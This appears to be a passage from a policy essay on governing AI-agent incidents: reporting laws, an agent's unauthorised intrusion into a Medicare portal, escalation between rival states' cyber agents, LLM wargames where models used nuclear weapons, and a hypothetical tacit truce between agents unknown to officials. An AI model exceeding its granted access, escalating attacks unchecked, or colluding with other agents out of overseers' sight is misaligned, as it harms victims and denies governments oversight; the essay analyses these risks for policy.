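- **California.** Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion that exposes only statistics probably falls outside it.
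- **European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Whether either of these intrusions was serious enough to count is open to argument.
- **New York.** A law that takes effect in January 2027 will set a 72-hour deadline for reports to the state.

These reports go to public authorities. None of the three laws clearly gives an organisation the right to be told when an agent has entered its system, so Services Australia could still have learned about the intrusion from a press report. A legislature could add that right, along with a right to the agent's records of the intrusion. The developer would also have to keep those records long enough to be searched later, since OpenAI found the Medicare incident in logs that were about eight weeks old.

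Australia is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report intrusions promptly. This would encourage companies to report the intrusions they find, but they also need a reason to look for them. The law could provide one by imposing a higher penalty when a victim or journalist discovers an intrusion that the company would have found through a reasonable search of its logs.

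## Systems of rival states: escalation, incident channels and undisclosed understandings

When an agent from OpenAI, an American company, intruded into the Medicare portal of Australia, an American ally, the company apologised to parliament. If the agent had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. No regulator has authority over both the American and Chinese governments, and an international court can normally hear a case between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction.

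### How two obedient agents escalate

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes two states that use AI agents against each other's networks. One state's agent is assigned to break in and learns that complex, aggressive attacks get it further. The other state's agent, which has to keep intruders out, learns that active defence, such as disabling the attacker's machines, works better than blocking. Although both agents are doing their jobs, their cyberattacks could become increasingly damaging without human oversight and procedures for managing escalation.

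It is hard for one side to prevent this alone. Suppose the attacking agent answers every countermeasure with $r$ times as much force, and the defending agent answers every attack with $s$ times as much. A full round multiplies the intensity by $rs$, so the exchange grows if $rs > 1$. With $r = 1.2$ and $s = 0.9$, the product is 1.08, so the exchange grows even though the defender always uses less force than it receives. If a round takes ten minutes, the intensity doubles in an hour and a half and grows about fortyfold in eight hours, which could pass while officials are asleep.

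The defending agent in this example always hits back with less force than it received, so officials who tested it without the other state's agent would probably call it restrained. Setting $s$ to 0.8 would make the exchange die down, but the officials can't know this without knowing $r$, which the other state keeps secret. SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where agents from different developers can interact. That could work for commercial agents, but a state that handed over its cyber agent would reveal how it attacks.

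Each state can still switch off its own agent, but the defender leaves its network exposed if it does so first. Nobody can pause both sides at once, the way the futures exchange paused trading during the flash crash.

### What happens in simulated wars

There seems to be no public record of such a spiral between real state agents, so most of the evidence comes from wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight language-model agents led fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Each game started with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation.

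All five models tested showed some escalation, and most escalated even from the neutral start. Arms races were common, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old, and all eight countries in each game used the same model.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides moved simultaneously. On each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

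The published percentages correspond to these counts, with each model playing 14 sides:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

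The accidents came from a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 had already chosen drastic actions in both cases, but not all-out war.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about 3 times in 1,000. However, Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain the difference. Testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it look very reluctant to use them.

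### How much the wargames show

One objection is that the models are imitating stories about war. Their training text contains many novels, films and strategy books in which crises get worse, and few accounts of crises that ended without escalating. Payne's game encourages this imitation by giving the models a ladder of escalation adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Gemini used the phrase "rationality of irrationality", which comes from Cold War writing on strategy. But a model that imitates war stories would be dangerous in a real command centre too. The objection is stronger when applied to the game's prompts, because a defence ministry would write very different instructions.

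Some evidence suggests that instructions can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier study's wargame design, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result also means that the earlier study's figures are a poor guide to how a carefully configured system would behave.

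A second objection is that simulated leaders have nothing at stake, such as family in the target city or votes at the next election. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often, perhaps because the computer models left out the non-material harms of war. Human players don't suffer real losses either, so they are a useful comparison. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive, but Lamparth and colleagues also reported considerable overall agreement between the two groups.

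Payne has published the code, but no independent group seems to have repeated the tournament. The wargames are reasonable evidence that language models can escalate in ways their users don't expect, and that behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. They can't provide a probability of war. They also don't closely match SIPRI's example, because a cyber agent makes thousands of small technical choices and may never face one that looks like a decision about war.

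### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement was a political statement with no procedure for checking compliance.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first dialogue was held shortly before their September summit in Washington (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the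 technology "super intelligence". Each announcement has only one sentence on the channel.

Neither sentence defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country. He added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

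If the victim in the Medicare case had been Chinese, American officials couldn't have warned Beijing during the about eight weeks before OpenAI found the intrusion, because they wouldn't have known about it either. Beijing might have found it first and called Washington, and American officials couldn't have explained it.

Even a prompt call may not be convincing. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and Washington tells them it was an accident. A government whose agent malfunctioned would always say so, but a government that had attacked on purpose might also claim an accident 90 percent of the time. The chance then falls only to $0.9/1.9$, or 47 percent. If Washington also hands over logs that a deliberate attacker could fake convincingly only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to $0.1/1.1$, or 9 percent. The channel therefore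 needs a way to share evidence, which both militaries will be reluctant to do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", which is much broader. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

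The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military operations. The declaration that the two leaders agreed with Vladimir Putin that day promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

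Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. It is also unclear what a person would have to approve. In an operation with 400 strikes, a general could approve the whole plan once, or officers could approve each strike. Both arguably involve a human, but only the second gives someone a chance to notice that the software has picked a wrong target.

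### The model of 1972

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned specific behaviour, such as simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, but didn't limit either navy's size or where it could sail. It also required ships watching the other side to keep a safe distance, and introduced signals for captains to announce what they were about to do. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and delegations from the two navies met every year to review them.

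| Arrangement | Written text | Conduct covered | Routine for checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Signed agreement | Specific manoeuvres, signals and mock attacks | Complaints through attachés and yearly meetings |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Official accounts of the meeting | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | None announced |
| AI-incident channel, September 2026 | One sentence from each government | "Incidents", undefined | A dialogue, with no published procedure |
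| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | None released | "Major" military operations, undefined | None announced |

The yearly meetings were probably as important as the rules, because officers who already knew each other could discuss a near miss without treating it as a diplomatic crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want the United States and China to talk regularly before a crisis occurs. The two countries have a poor record of speaking to each other during crises. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

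In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That model suits drones and uncrewed ships well. Two navies could agree that an uncrewed vessel must keep a certain distance, show that no one is aboard, and never aim a weapon at a crewed ship.

The idea is harder to adapt to cyber agents. In a near miss at sea, each captain saw the other ship and its flag, so both navies had a record of the event. A network intrusion may leave only one side with a record, and the other can deny everything. The 1972 agreement didn't regulate submerged submarines, presumably because neither navy wanted to reveal where its submarines were. An agreement on cyber agents could still put a few systems off limits, such as those that control nuclear weapons, and require both sides to discuss suspected violations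 every year. Each state could then at least build the prohibition into its own agents.

### Who can bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who can commit a state to a treaty. Under article 7, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document naming them as the state's representative, unless the practice of the states concerned shows that they regarded the person as authorised. Under article 8, if someone without authority agrees to a treaty, that act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

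Article 47 covers a representative who has authority but exceeds secret instructions. The state normally remains bound unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. This protects the other side much as apparent authority does in private contracts, unlike the American rule that left the Idaho farmers uninsured.

Two AI agents can't conclude a treaty by themselves, because full powers designate persons. They could negotiate a text for ministers to sign, which raises few new legal problems if the ministers read it. Cases in which the agents never produce a text are more difficult.

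### A truce that nobody signed

The following example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no documented case of it between state systems. Two rival states use agents to probe each other's networks. Whenever state A's agent enters state B's electricity grid, B's agent enters A's grid within minutes, and A's agent loses access it had spent weeks gaining. Both agents learn to avoid the other state's grid. After six months neither enters it, although both governments still authorise them to do so and no official in either government knows about the change.

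The mechanism is the same as in tacit collusion between pricing programs, but here the outcome may be good, since restraint can prevent harm such as a blackout in a hospital. However, no one with authority chose the terms. The agents might have learned to spare power stations but not water supplies, or to spare each other and route their attacks through a neutral country. And if state A replaces its model, the new agent may enter B's grid on its first day. A's officials would see this as a routine, authorised operation, but to B's officials it would look like the sudden end of six months of restraint.

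Human subordinates have done something similar. On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing soldiers often avoided killing each other for weeks by firing at predictable times or deliberately missing, mostly without negotiating. Their generals objected, and broke up many of these truces by ordering raids, which were harder to fake than shelling. The generals could find out about a truce by visiting the trenches or questioning a sergeant, but a minister would have to detect one between AI agents from logs, where the only sign would be that an agent had stopped doing something.

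### Disclosure laws and agreements without a text

Legislatures already have trouble keeping track of agreements that people make on purpose. The United States Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in August 1972, after senators discovered secret commitments to several foreign governments. The act requires the executive to send Congress the international agreements it makes, including those that don't need the Senate's approval. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which had taken effect three months earlier, didn't need that approval. In 1978 Congress extended the act to spoken agreements, which officials have to put in writing.

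Governments can avoid such laws by making a promise politically rather than legally binding. Congress partly closed this gap with an amendment that took effect in September 2023. The State Department now reports monthly on agreements and on "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if a senior member of a foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The department must also publish most of the texts.

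But the amendment exempts non-binding instruments made or carried out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exemption covers the bodies most likely to run military cyber agents. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as a purely spoken, non-binding promise, may not count as an instrument, and if it does, the amendment could still exempt it.

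Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives parliament more power but covers fewer documents. The government must normally put a treaty before parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers must explain why the treaty should still be ratified and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can vote against it again. But the Act covers only written, legally binding agreements that need ratification or a similar step, so it would not apply to the Shenzhen understanding or the hypothetical truce.

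International law relies less on written documents. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to this spoken promise. The hypothetical truce isn't a promise, because nobody decided to make one, whereas the minister knew what he was promising. It also isn't customary law, which requires states to follow a practice because they believe the law demands it.

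A disclosure law could therefore apply once a responsible official learns of the pattern and chooses to keep it or rely on it, because the state then has a policy towards another state. The law could require the official to record what each side refrains from, since when, and what would end the restraint. American officials already have to write down spoken agreements, so this would be a modest extension. An official who discovers the pattern and ends it would have nothing to report under this rule, though a legislature might want to know about that too.

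Officials can avoid the duty by not looking, just as a developer can avoid reporting intrusions by not searching its logs. A legislature could require a regular comparison between what agents may do and what they actually do. If a military authorises twelve types of operation and its agent hasn't used three of them for six months, someone should explain why. The agent may have found no opportunity, but there may also be a truce. American law already requires the Defense Department to notify Congress's defence committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, but this wouldn't reveal a truce, because restraint produces no operation to report.

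### When secrecy protects restraint

Publishing secret understandings between rival states could end some of the restraint they produce. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Soviet leaders agreed to keep this quiet, and the public didn't learn the full story for decades. If Kennedy had announced the assurance, Congress and the NATO allies might have forced him to withdraw it.

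The same could happen to a truce between cyber agents. A government that publicly promised to leave a rival's grid alone would face domestic accusations of weakness and would show other adversaries which retaliation had worked. It would also reveal that its agents had once been inside the grid.

But the secrecy of 1962 also misled Americans, who believed for years that Kennedy had prevailed through firmness alone, and later leaders may have learned the wrong lesson. Secrecy also prevents voters from objecting to a bad truce. If two governments' agents left each other alone and both targeted a weaker third country, the victims would have good reason to want the arrangement published.

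Confidential review by legislators is a reasonable compromise. The American president already must report covert operations to the congressional intelligence committees, and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee examines secret work in private. Such a committee could ask whether a truce serves the country, whether it harms anyone else, and whether the next software update will end it by accident. Its members could object privately or restrict funding without exposing the arrangement.

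This is closer to institutional than democratic oversight, because members can't tell voters what they have learned. They also depend on the executive to show them the right records, as the Australian ombudsman did during Robodebt. A committee would need its own technical staff with access to the agents' logs. The law could restore some public control by requiring the government to publish the number of such patterns each year, and their details after a fixed period unless the committee votes to extend that period.

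Confidential review makes little sense for the Shenzhen understanding. Bessent has already announced it on television, and keeping the wording vague does not help a rule that keeps humans in charge of major military operations deter anyone. Publishing a text would show whether the two governments mean the same thing by "major" and "involved", and would give Congress something specific to ask the Pentagon about.
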